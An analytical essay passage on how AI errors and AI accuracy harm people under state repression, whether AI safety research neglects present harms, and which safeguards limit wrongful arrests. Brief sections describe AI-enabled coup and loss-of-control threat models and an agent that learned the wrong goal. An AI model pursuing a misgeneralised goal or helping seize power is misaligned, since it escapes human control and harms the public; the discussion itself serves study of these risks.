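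### Do better-informed rulers hurt fewer bystanders?

The earlier example, in which the precise system spared thousands of bystanders, assumed that a government would arrest only the people the system flagged. In Syria, the government does seem to have been more selective when it had better information. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that rulers face a dilemma over the internet. Cutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but rulers then can't monitor what people write online to find their opponents.

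In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, Gohdes summarises findings from a database of state violence in Syria from 2011 to 2015. The violence tended to be highly targeted where and when the government left the internet on, while more of it was indiscriminate where the government slowed or cut the connection. Online surveillance mattered less in areas where the regime had its own people on the ground, presumably because they could already name its opponents.

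This pattern does not prove that information spared bystanders. Gohdes also found that the government timed large shutdowns to coincide with offensives, so a decision to attack a whole district could explain both the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing. But Xu cites research on communist Bulgaria that is consistent with her argument. As the secret police there learned more about individuals, surveillance and targeted repression replaced mass repression. Ordinary residents may be safer under a well-informed secret police than an ignorant one, but organisers are in more danger.

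### Mass detention in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in north-west China, the government gathered far more information about people and detained far more of them. It may have held up to one million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, according to estimates in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. One of the government's main surveillance systems there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data on everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate.

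Human Rights Watch had a security company take apart a copy of the platform's mobile app. The platform could prompt an investigation if people used a phone registered to someone else, used more electricity than "normal" or left their home area without permission. The app treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and it treated people's frequent avoidance of the front door as a warning sign. It also told officers to investigate the relatives of anyone with a new phone number.

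Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people whom officials detained in camps in Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018, well over 100 of them on a single day. The platform flagged one woman, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. Other reasons on the list include repeatedly switching off a phone, having "unstable thoughts" and being young. Officials, including police officers, decided whom to detain without a court or a prosecutor, and the detainees had no right to a lawyer.

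Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions. About four in five of the people detained for that reason were on the list because of a relative. Officials accused the rest, roughly 40 people or 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. The list records no accusation that anyone in this group took part in or planned violence.

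If the platform is supposed to find terrorists, as the government says, nearly everyone on the Aksu list is a false positive. But it recorded Ms. T's calls correctly, down to the second, and it worked as a search for people with relatives abroad. The authorities claim to target criminals "with precision", but more accurate software would not have helped Ms. T as long as they regarded a call from her sister as suspicious.

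Quotas also limit how much accuracy can help. An official in the region told Human Rights Watch that officers at first arrested people who had spread terrorism videos, funded a banned group or joined riots. Later, every area had a quota and officers "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people they thought lazy. If police must arrest 1,000 people in a town with 100 militants, they will arrest at least 900 innocent people even if their software makes no mistakes.

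Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch calls predictive policing platforms a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. If she is right, the software mainly supplied names and a justification, and a much less accurate program could have done so almost as well.

### How false accusations weaken deterrence

Errors on this scale can also hurt the ruler, because people obey partly in the hope that it will keep them safe. In a simple model, everyone the system flags receives the same penalty. A dissident's chance of punishment is then the system's sensitivity, and an obedient person's chance is its false positive rate. The benefit of obeying is the difference between them:

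incentive to comply = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × penalty

Suppose the penalty is ten years in prison. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the incentive to obey is half the penalty, so obeying saves a person five years on average. If the false positive rate rises to 0.4, the incentive falls to a fifth of the penalty, and obeying saves only two years. Someone who would have stayed at home to avoid five extra years might risk two. If the two rates are equal, obeying gives no protection.

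The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas similarly argued that indiscriminate violence in civil wars tends to backfire, because people who stay out of trouble are no safer than those who join the rebels. Xu cites work by Siegel showing that targeted repression is better than random repression at preventing people from mobilising, at any level of intensity. Xu also notes that large-scale indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash, bring sanctions and split the ruling elite.

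Errors that weaken a ruler can still be disastrous for everyone else, because the ruler might respond to weaker deterrence by making the punishment harsher. With a false positive rate of 0.4, the penalty would have to rise from ten years to 25 to restore the original incentive. An obedient person's expected time in prison would then rise from one year to ten.

The error rate also has to be extraordinarily high before it weakens deterrence much. A false positive rate of 0.4 means punishing 40% of all obedient people. In Xinjiang, one million detainees would be about 8% of the Turkic Muslim population. Even if all of them had been obedient, a sensitivity of 0.6 would leave an incentive to obey of about 0.52 (0.6 minus 0.08), although the share detained may have been much higher in some communities.

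For most rulers, missing dissidents is the bigger weakness. In the earlier example, switching from the crude system to the precise one raises the incentive to comply almost fivefold, almost entirely because sensitivity rises from 20% to 95%. A count of the people seized leaves out those who keep quiet because they are now more likely to be caught.

### Does unpredictable punishment help a ruler?

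The formula assumes that people know the error rates and face a simple choice between obeying and dissenting. In Xinjiang, people had to guess which everyday acts were dangerous, and a cautious person might have stopped phoning abroad, travelling and praying all at once. Ms. T's sister says she has had no direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since the police questioned Ms. T about her. Because vague rules can suppress much more than the state punishes, some rulers may want people not to know what could get them arrested.

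Vague rules, however, affect behavior differently from random arrests. If avoiding foreign calls makes arrest less likely, people have a reason to avoid them even when they don't know exactly what the police are looking for. Being careful gains them nothing if police fill a quota with whoever is nearest. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) argues that surveillance deters civic participation because people fear targeted repression, and a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities supported this argument. That fear depends on believing that the state can identify who takes part.

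Fear of surveillance may also fade. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reassess the risk. A system that misses most offences would probably lose its effect sooner. An inaccurate system can still frighten people for a while if they believe it is accurate.

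### Rulers misled by their own systems

Repression can also damage the information that a ruler relies on. Citizens who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a harsh government may find it harder to tell who opposes it. The political scientist Eddie Yang has argued that AI has the same problem, because censored training text contains few examples of the dissent that the software is supposed to recognise. A more advanced model may not solve this if people never wrote down what they thought.

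Officials can make the information worse. The Xinjiang app scores them on how well they complete their tasks, but the official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said they had too many to do properly. When the platform lost track of someone, officers would visit his home and ask whether he had been working in the fields. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

This probably kept some people out of the camps, because police had at first detained anyone officers marked as suspicious. But it also filled the platform with reassuring reports that nobody had checked. A supervisor reading them could believe that the system was working well and the villages were calm.

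Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who study politics and technology, have warned that AI could reinforce autocrats' false beliefs and make them more dangerous. It is hard to say whether these false beliefs would help or harm their citizens. A ruler who doesn't notice growing anger may fail to crush a movement in time, but may also keep a hated policy until people riot. A ruler who imagines a conspiracy may jail thousands of people to stop it.

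### Rulers who need fewer people

The officers who faked their checks illustrate a limit on every dictator's power. Dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove this limit. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person might be able to seize power without persuading many others to help. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

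AI shows small signs of replacing people in today's police forces. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Xu points out that digital surveillance also spares rulers from building a large bureaucracy of human spies who might turn against them.

But China's rulers still rely heavily on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed, argues that their control depends less on face recognition and GPS tracking than on the people who carry out surveillance. The Xinjiang platform also depended on officers going from house to house.

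AI would have to be reliable as well as capable to replace these people. Police can use a face matcher that is often wrong, because officers still make the arrests. But a ruler who has replaced the army with software could lose power if the software failed during an uprising. Unreliable AI therefore offers some protection against this kind of takeover, as long as would-be dictators know it is unreliable. A general who overtrusts it might attempt a coup that fails but still kills many people.

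### When is each danger greater?

Accurate AI is worse where a government has a limited number of opponents, cannot easily find them and would otherwise have to make concessions to the public. More accurate software lets it jail the organisers of a movement and leave most other people alone, which makes a backlash less likely. The harm can last for decades if the movement would have won reforms or removed the government.

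Inaccurate AI is more dangerous than accurate AI where police have to act quickly on weak evidence, penalties are severe, and the government would leave people alone if it knew they were harmless. A government that bombs a district because it cannot find the fighters there may kill fewer civilians with better information. In a campaign like the one in Xinjiang, accuracy protects people much less, because the government treats ordinary behaviour as a threat and sets quotas for arrests.

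Accurate, reliable AI is probably more dangerous in the hands of a repressive state over the long term, though errors may well hurt more people in the short term, since bystanders usually far outnumber dissidents. A government that makes many mistakes still has to worry about angry citizens and officials who stop doing their jobs. With good enough AI, a government could identify those citizens before they organise and replace those officials.

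## Do safety arguments about highly capable AI neglect these harms?

Much AI safety research concerns the risk that future AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Critics say this research neglects people already harmed by much weaker systems. They say that present harms get less money and attention, that concern about advanced AI causes this, and that safety researchers' disaster scenarios leave out systems that work badly. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in strength and is weakest for the claim about cause.

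### The assumption that AI works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to assume that an AI system works and go straight to asking whether people will use it ethically. For instance, an audit of a hiring tool usually checks whether the tool selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised.

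To show how often the assumption is false, they collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Developers use a poor design or bad data, or leave out safeguards | Idaho's formula for disabled people's care budgets, which developers built after discarding two-thirds of their records |
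| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions or uses its designers did not plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication failure | The seller overstates what the product can do | Amazon promoted face recognition to police with thresholds of 80% or 85%, then told critics that police should use 95% or 99% |

One of their cases is on the scale of the welfare scandals. In 2014 journalists found that international students in Britain had cheated on English tests by having other people sit them. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results, although it lacked the expertise to check those results. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate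 ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 were wrong. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only some won by disproving the cheating allegation.

These harms have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. People also often know how to prevent them, by telephoning a claimant or checking an alibi. Research on superintelligence has neither advantage, and a donor who wants to be sure of helping someone might reasonably start with people in jail or in debt. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar complaint that the editors of the journal *Nature* made in 2023: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

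In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that companies might prefer to focus on the distant danger of losing control of AI. Profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so studying that risk costs a company little, while taking responsibility for present harms could be expensive.

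### Where the money goes

Müller and Spielkamp say that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on *alignment*, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That figure comes from a 2023 overview, and spending has grown quickly since. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, will more than double its AI safety donations in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026.

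The largest comparable fund on the other side seems to be Humanity AI. Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched it in October 2025 with $500 million over five years, according to Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*. That averages $100 million a year. Macroscopic alone plans to give about that much in 2026, and Longview's total rose by $177 million in six months. Humanity AI's money is for responsible AI in general, so only part of it is likely to go to policing, welfare or war.

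Large donors give more to AI safety, but the categories overlap, since Macroscopic's AI safety work includes preventing misuse, which could cover some abuses by governments. Philanthropy also pays for only part of the work on present harms. Public money paid for Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry and the US government's tests of face recognition. A full comparison would have to include these, as well as spending on lawsuits and newspaper investigations, and could find that either field gets more money.

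### Who pays attention to what?

The public pays more attention to AI's present harms than to existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed people in the United States and Britain. Respondents thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom campaign on AI, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people. They found that concern rose with messages about nearer problems, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. These examples don't include coercive harms such as arrests, false debts or air strikes, so people can worry a great deal about present-day AI and still overlook its coercive uses.

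Expert attention is more lopsided. More than 100 experts, along with nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report covers only general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which excludes Robodebt, MiDAS and the software that matched Robert Dillon's face. It also narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition included bias and privacy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say they leave those subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel.

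Bengio and colleagues still give unreliable AI a section of about five pages, compared with eight for loss of control. They warn that no current technique can ensure the reliability that critical uses require, and they cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Their table of documented failures includes invented legal precedents and a non-existent discount for bereaved passengers, but nothing from policing, welfare or war. They give much less coverage to settings like these, where a state can act on an error, than to reliability in general.

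### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that focusing on highly capable AI must lead people to neglect present harms, because attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about. Laws written for superintelligence may also fit present problems badly. For example, restricting the release of AI models might make a rogue system less likely but leave outsiders less able to examine the models that governments already use.

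Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim on public opinion in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed some people five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated the different dangers.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers became slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did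 not reproduce it.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, treats this as proof that the distraction claim is false. The survey is good evidence about opinions but provides little about budgets, since a donor who rates both dangers as serious still has to divide limited money between them. Participants also read only a handful of headlines once, which is a weak stand-in for years of news coverage and lobbying.

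As evidence of influence on policy, Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2022 Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that safety funders had access to lawmakers. To show crowding out, they would also need to identify a policing or welfare measure that was set aside as a result.

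Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at that year's international AI summit in Paris. If fear of catastrophe had been holding back other concerns, those concerns should have gained ground afterwards, but in the US government they seem to have lost ground too. At the summit Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration went on to shrink the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians. This is weak evidence, because a change of government explains both. Still, it fits better with concern about catastrophe and concern about other harms rising and falling together than with one displacing the other.

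### Did AI companies change what "safety" means?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, describe another way in which talk of catastrophe could cause harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced an exacting engineering idea of safety with a vague one.

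Society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology. Engineers then write a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that a particular system in a particular setting stays within that limit. On one common scale for safety equipment, the lowest grade allows equipment to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. Israel's Lavender system was reportedly wrong about one person in ten. These rates measure different things, but the comparison suggests that some military AI may fall far short of the standards engineers apply to a chemical plant.

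Khlaaf and Myers West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when it should show that a system meets one. Other AI companies' safety cases are meant to support claims, for example that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that a military official who sees the words "safety case" will assume that a system has passed the older, stricter kind of test. They also blame safety organisations for supporting the argument that America must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of China.

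They make a good case that the vocabulary has changed, but it is harder to tell whether this has changed any decision. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence, and the task force ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Rivalry with China could have produced that haste even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The argument would be much stronger with an example of an official who approved a system because of a misleading safety case.

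### What the threat models leave out

A *threat model* is an account of how a particular harm could come about. Raji and colleagues object to the threat model in which AI escapes human control. They argue that anyone who fears AI will work too well is assuming that it works at all. In 2022 they called the fear "extremely premature", but AI has since become far more capable, so that judgement about timing is much less convincing now.

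Their objection also leaves out the difference between capability and reliability. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could navigate well but had learned the wrong goal. Fears of losing control of AI concern the same kind of fault in a much more capable system, which could not be relied on to do what people want. Bengio and colleagues accordingly list loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability.

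Safety researchers have also studied more mundane failures for at least a decade. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, covers five research problems related to accidents in machine learning. One is how a system behaves when its inputs differ from its training data. A face matcher has this problem if it works well on clear photographs but badly on shadowed images.

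The threat models do, however, leave out harms from mediocre systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires advanced capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Focusing on capability makes sense for preventing a takeover, but it would not flag a mediocre system. In the earlier model of trust, the system that harmed the most innocent people was right 80% of the time, and a test for dangerous capabilities would not have flagged it. Such a test would also not reveal that an agency plans to treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud.

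Some critics of the safety field overlook the same problem. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think policymakers should worry less about superintelligence and more about discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. But they also argue that a catastrophically misaligned AI is unlikely to get much power, because people won't trust a system with important tasks until it has proved reliable in minor ones. MiDAS is a counterexample, since Michigan let it accuse people of fraud on its own although most of its findings were wrong. The essay also excludes military AI, where the pressure to skip such trials may be greatest.

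Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and pays too little attention to what happens after a model is released. Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database draw on news reports, so they contain only the failures that journalists found and chose to cover.

### Are the larger stakes a good enough reply?

Many people who work on advanced AI would accept that present harms are real but argue that a takeover could cause far greater losses. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Even a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, about 50 times the number of people who died at the school in Minab.

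Müller and Spielkamp object to calculations that multiply a small probability by countless future generations, because they make almost any present concern look trivial. The figures above avoid that objection because they count only people alive today. The probability is the weaker part of the calculation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts it with astronomers' estimate in early 2025 that an asteroid had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That estimate came from measurements, and further measurements settled the question. There are no past AI takeovers to count, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. But a guess may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

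Brookings had a different reason for putting present harms first. It thought highly capable AI was still remote, and in July 2025 it wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. AI agents now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so that argument no longer works.

A better objection is that we can't tell from the size of a danger where the next dollar will do the most good. Ten million dollars would pay for 200,000 phone calls, at $50 each, to people accused of benefit fraud, enough to reach everyone in Michigan's full review three times. The same money would save 8,000 lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, but only eight if the reduction were one in a billion, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

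Adding up expected deaths is also only one way to weigh harm. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr described a way of judging risk in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. By that standard, Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail are worse than the same number of days spread across many people. Starr thought democracies combine this concern for the individual with concern for society as a whole. A state also has a particular duty to the people it jails, and the fact that a pandemic would be worse does not excuse a police force for arresting the wrong person.

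Another reply is that other fields already deal with present harms, and to a large extent they do. Civil rights lawyers, journalists, judges and public inquiries uncovered most of the known cases, and Raji and colleagues point to established regulators of medical devices and transport that could do more. But in policing and welfare, most of this work begins after someone has been hurt. Many of the legal tools that Raji and colleagues recommend also come from consumer protection law, which is designed to protect customers who buy bad products. In a coercive setting, the agency is the customer, and the injured person never chose the product.

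A researcher who specialises in advanced AI can fairly leave these harms to other fields, but that defence is weaker for a government or a large foundation, which has to decide how much funding each field should get.

### Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous weapons

Early in 2026, both concerns arose in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on the company's behalf to allow two uses. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ten years earlier.

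One of the uses was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for this and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. The other was mass surveillance of Americans, which he worried AI would do well because it could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

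Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. If that work succeeds, much of his objection to the weapons disappears, but the objection to surveillance gets stronger as AI improves.

The refusal carried a commercial risk. The Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic and to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. The Pentagon had already begun that process and had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. Anthropic's refusal despite this risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who worry about advanced AI do not care about unreliable AI.

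Still, the refusal covered little of what goes wrong in practice. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons and the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and planning operations. American missiles hit the school in Minab two days after his statement, and officials say humans approve every strike. A ban on weapons that operate without humans would not have prevented an error that several people had the chance to catch. Amodei also didn't say how reliable a weapon would have to be, the kind of threshold Khlaaf and Myers West want society to set in advance.

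### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to separate present harms from existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller ethical and social harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

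Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how this could happen. AI first causes several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, unemployment and accidents, and each makes society less able to deal with the others. For instance, disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and repeated emergencies use up the staff and money needed for the next one, as Covid did in British hospitals. Together the harms could lead to a permanent dictatorship, a gradual loss of human control, or a world too weak to stop an AI takeover.

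This account covers unreliable AI. Bales notes that organisations may use a system that makes more mistakes than people if it is cheaper, especially if others bear the consequences of its accidents. MiDAS fits this description well, because the people it accused bore most of the consequences of its mistakes.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and he chooses to focus on how things could go badly. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident might instead lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. The welfare scandals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands mostly went this way. The harm stopped growing, although the corrections came much too late for many families.

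All three places had courts, journalists and elections that could force a correction. People in Xinjiang had no such protection, and the Pentagon has been able to withhold its inquiry into Minab. Harms seem most likely to accumulate where officials can hide errors or ignore them, and a government that used AI to rule with fewer people would be freer to do both. People who fear an AI-enabled seizure of power therefore have a practical reason to care about wrongful arrests today.

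The possibility that present harms will lead to a catastrophe should not be the only reason to care about them. If it were, they would stop mattering whenever someone showed that they would not lead to one. Brian Russell's bankruptcy was a serious wrong even if it made no difference to the future of civilisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly treats systemic harms in general as extremely serious, although unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

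### Which version of the charge survives?

The claim about threat models is the most convincing, though it is too broad. Safety researchers do study unreliable systems, but they mostly study the systems themselves, while many wrongful actions depend on the agency using them. Testing a model in a laboratory would not show whether a detective will leave contrary evidence out of a warrant application.

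The distraction claim, by contrast, has little support so far. It would be more credible if, for example, a foundation's records showed that it had cut grants for work on policing to pay for alignment research. Without such evidence, critics have a stronger argument if they point to the gap itself, because it would need filling even if nobody worried about superintelligence.

Some of the work would suit people already in the safety field. For example, an evaluator who measures how often a model gives false answers could also show those answers to intelligence analysts or benefits staff under realistic time pressure and count how many they act on.

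## Which safeguards reduce harm from errors, and what do they leave untouched?

A mistaken software flag usually has to get past several people before it leads to an arrest, a debt or a strike, so an agency has several chances to stop it. Stopping it early matters because later safeguards often depend on the person harmed, who may not know that software was involved or may be unable to object.

### Testing under real conditions

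Testing before purchase can keep a bad system from producing flags, provided the test resembles the job. Gerchick and Cagle point out that government laboratories don't have the photo database that a particular police force searches, and that their tests don't capture the trouble officers have choosing among the results. A force could fill these gaps by filming volunteers on local security cameras at night, searching its own database for them and having its own staff decide whether any result is the right person. Some volunteers' photographs should be left out of the database to show how often staff pick a lookalike.

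Such a test has to be large. If 300 searches for absent people produce no false match, the force can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 searches without a false match. The force should also check the rate for each demographic group separately. Gerchick and Cagle cite an algorithm from the company NEC that found the right person in more than 98% of searches in some government tests. In other tests, its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times the rate for white men.

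When Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applications, the city found bias that tests on old data had missed. But testing a model does not assess the penalties that follow a flag, such as those under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule for childcare benefits.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of a false positive

Raising the threshold also prevents false flags, but the system then misses more real targets. The table shows this tradeoff at each threshold by applying the National Physical Laboratory's results for the British police database to 2,000 searches, half of them for people in the database.

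| Change in threshold | Additional searches that find the right person | Additional searches that return a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 |

The last reduction adds 65 false matches for each additional person found. That might be acceptable if officers only checked whether each person was in prison at the time of the crime, but not if they arrested everyone the search returned. An agency that starts using flags for more serious action should therefore raise its threshold.

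Police who control the threshold themselves can easily undo this safeguard, as British police chiefs did in 2024. A threshold also does not correct a false record, like the one that listed the school in Minab as part of a naval base.

### Independent evidence before an arrest

Requiring corroboration can stop police from turning a false match into an arrest, but the new evidence has to show more than a resemblance to the culprit. In the earlier example, a search of 38.5 million photographs left about 40 equally plausible candidates, each with a 2.5% chance of being the culprit. Suppose a licence plate reader recorded one candidate's car near the crime, and that this is 100 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. His odds of guilt rise from 1:39 to 100:39, a probability of about 72%. If a witness instead picks him from a lineup because he looks like the culprit, the probability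 hardly changes, since the other 39 candidates do too.

Detroit's early rules did not deal with this problem. BridgeDetroit reports that the police bought face recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. Under the policy they adopted in 2019, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. Detectives could still put the matched person in a lineup and treat the witness's choice as further evidence. In February 2023 they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking.

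The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit closed this gap. Under the terms in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone, and a match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. Before seeking a warrant, a detective must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, which makes it harder to compare faces and pick the one most like the culprit's. Police may not tell witnesses about the match or show them the photograph that the software matched.

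Analysts must also record the quality of the suspect's image and how many other database photographs of the matched person the search did not return. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or the lighting in that picture.

Detroit police made nine face recognition searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, which implies about 100 in 2023. One of the nine produced a lead. In 2020, about 60% of 115 requests produced leads, so the number of leads fell from roughly 69 in 2020 to one in 2025.

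The department attributes the decline to policies it adopted in August 2024 under the settlement, but the decline must have begun earlier. At the 2023 pace, police would have made almost 60 searches by the end of July 2024, yet they made only 28 in the whole year. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the police chief announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case became public. He said police would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Bad publicity may also have discouraged detectives from using the software.

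The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest, so the change in wrongful arrests is unknown. Still, nine searches a year cannot lead to many wrongful arrests, even if detectives handle every search badly. All nine were for Black males, so any remaining errors would probably still fall mainly on Black residents. The number of correct leads in 2020 is also unknown, so it is hard to say what the city gave up.

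In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, applied a similar principle to the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio. He wrote that the Constitution does not let police arrest someone based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. He refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

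The court has not found at this early stage that Kilmer relied only on the match, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling. But the prospect of being sued could influence detectives more than internal rules do. According to Osorio's complaint, Kilmer's department already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

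### Does human oversight work?

Many policies rely on a weaker safeguard, in which a person reviews the machine's output and makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also make matters worse by legitimising bad systems, since an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the promise that staff will catch its mistakes, then blame the staff when they don't.

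In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, even minimal human review made a court's use of an algorithm seem about as fair as a judge's decision, which supports the concern about legitimacy.

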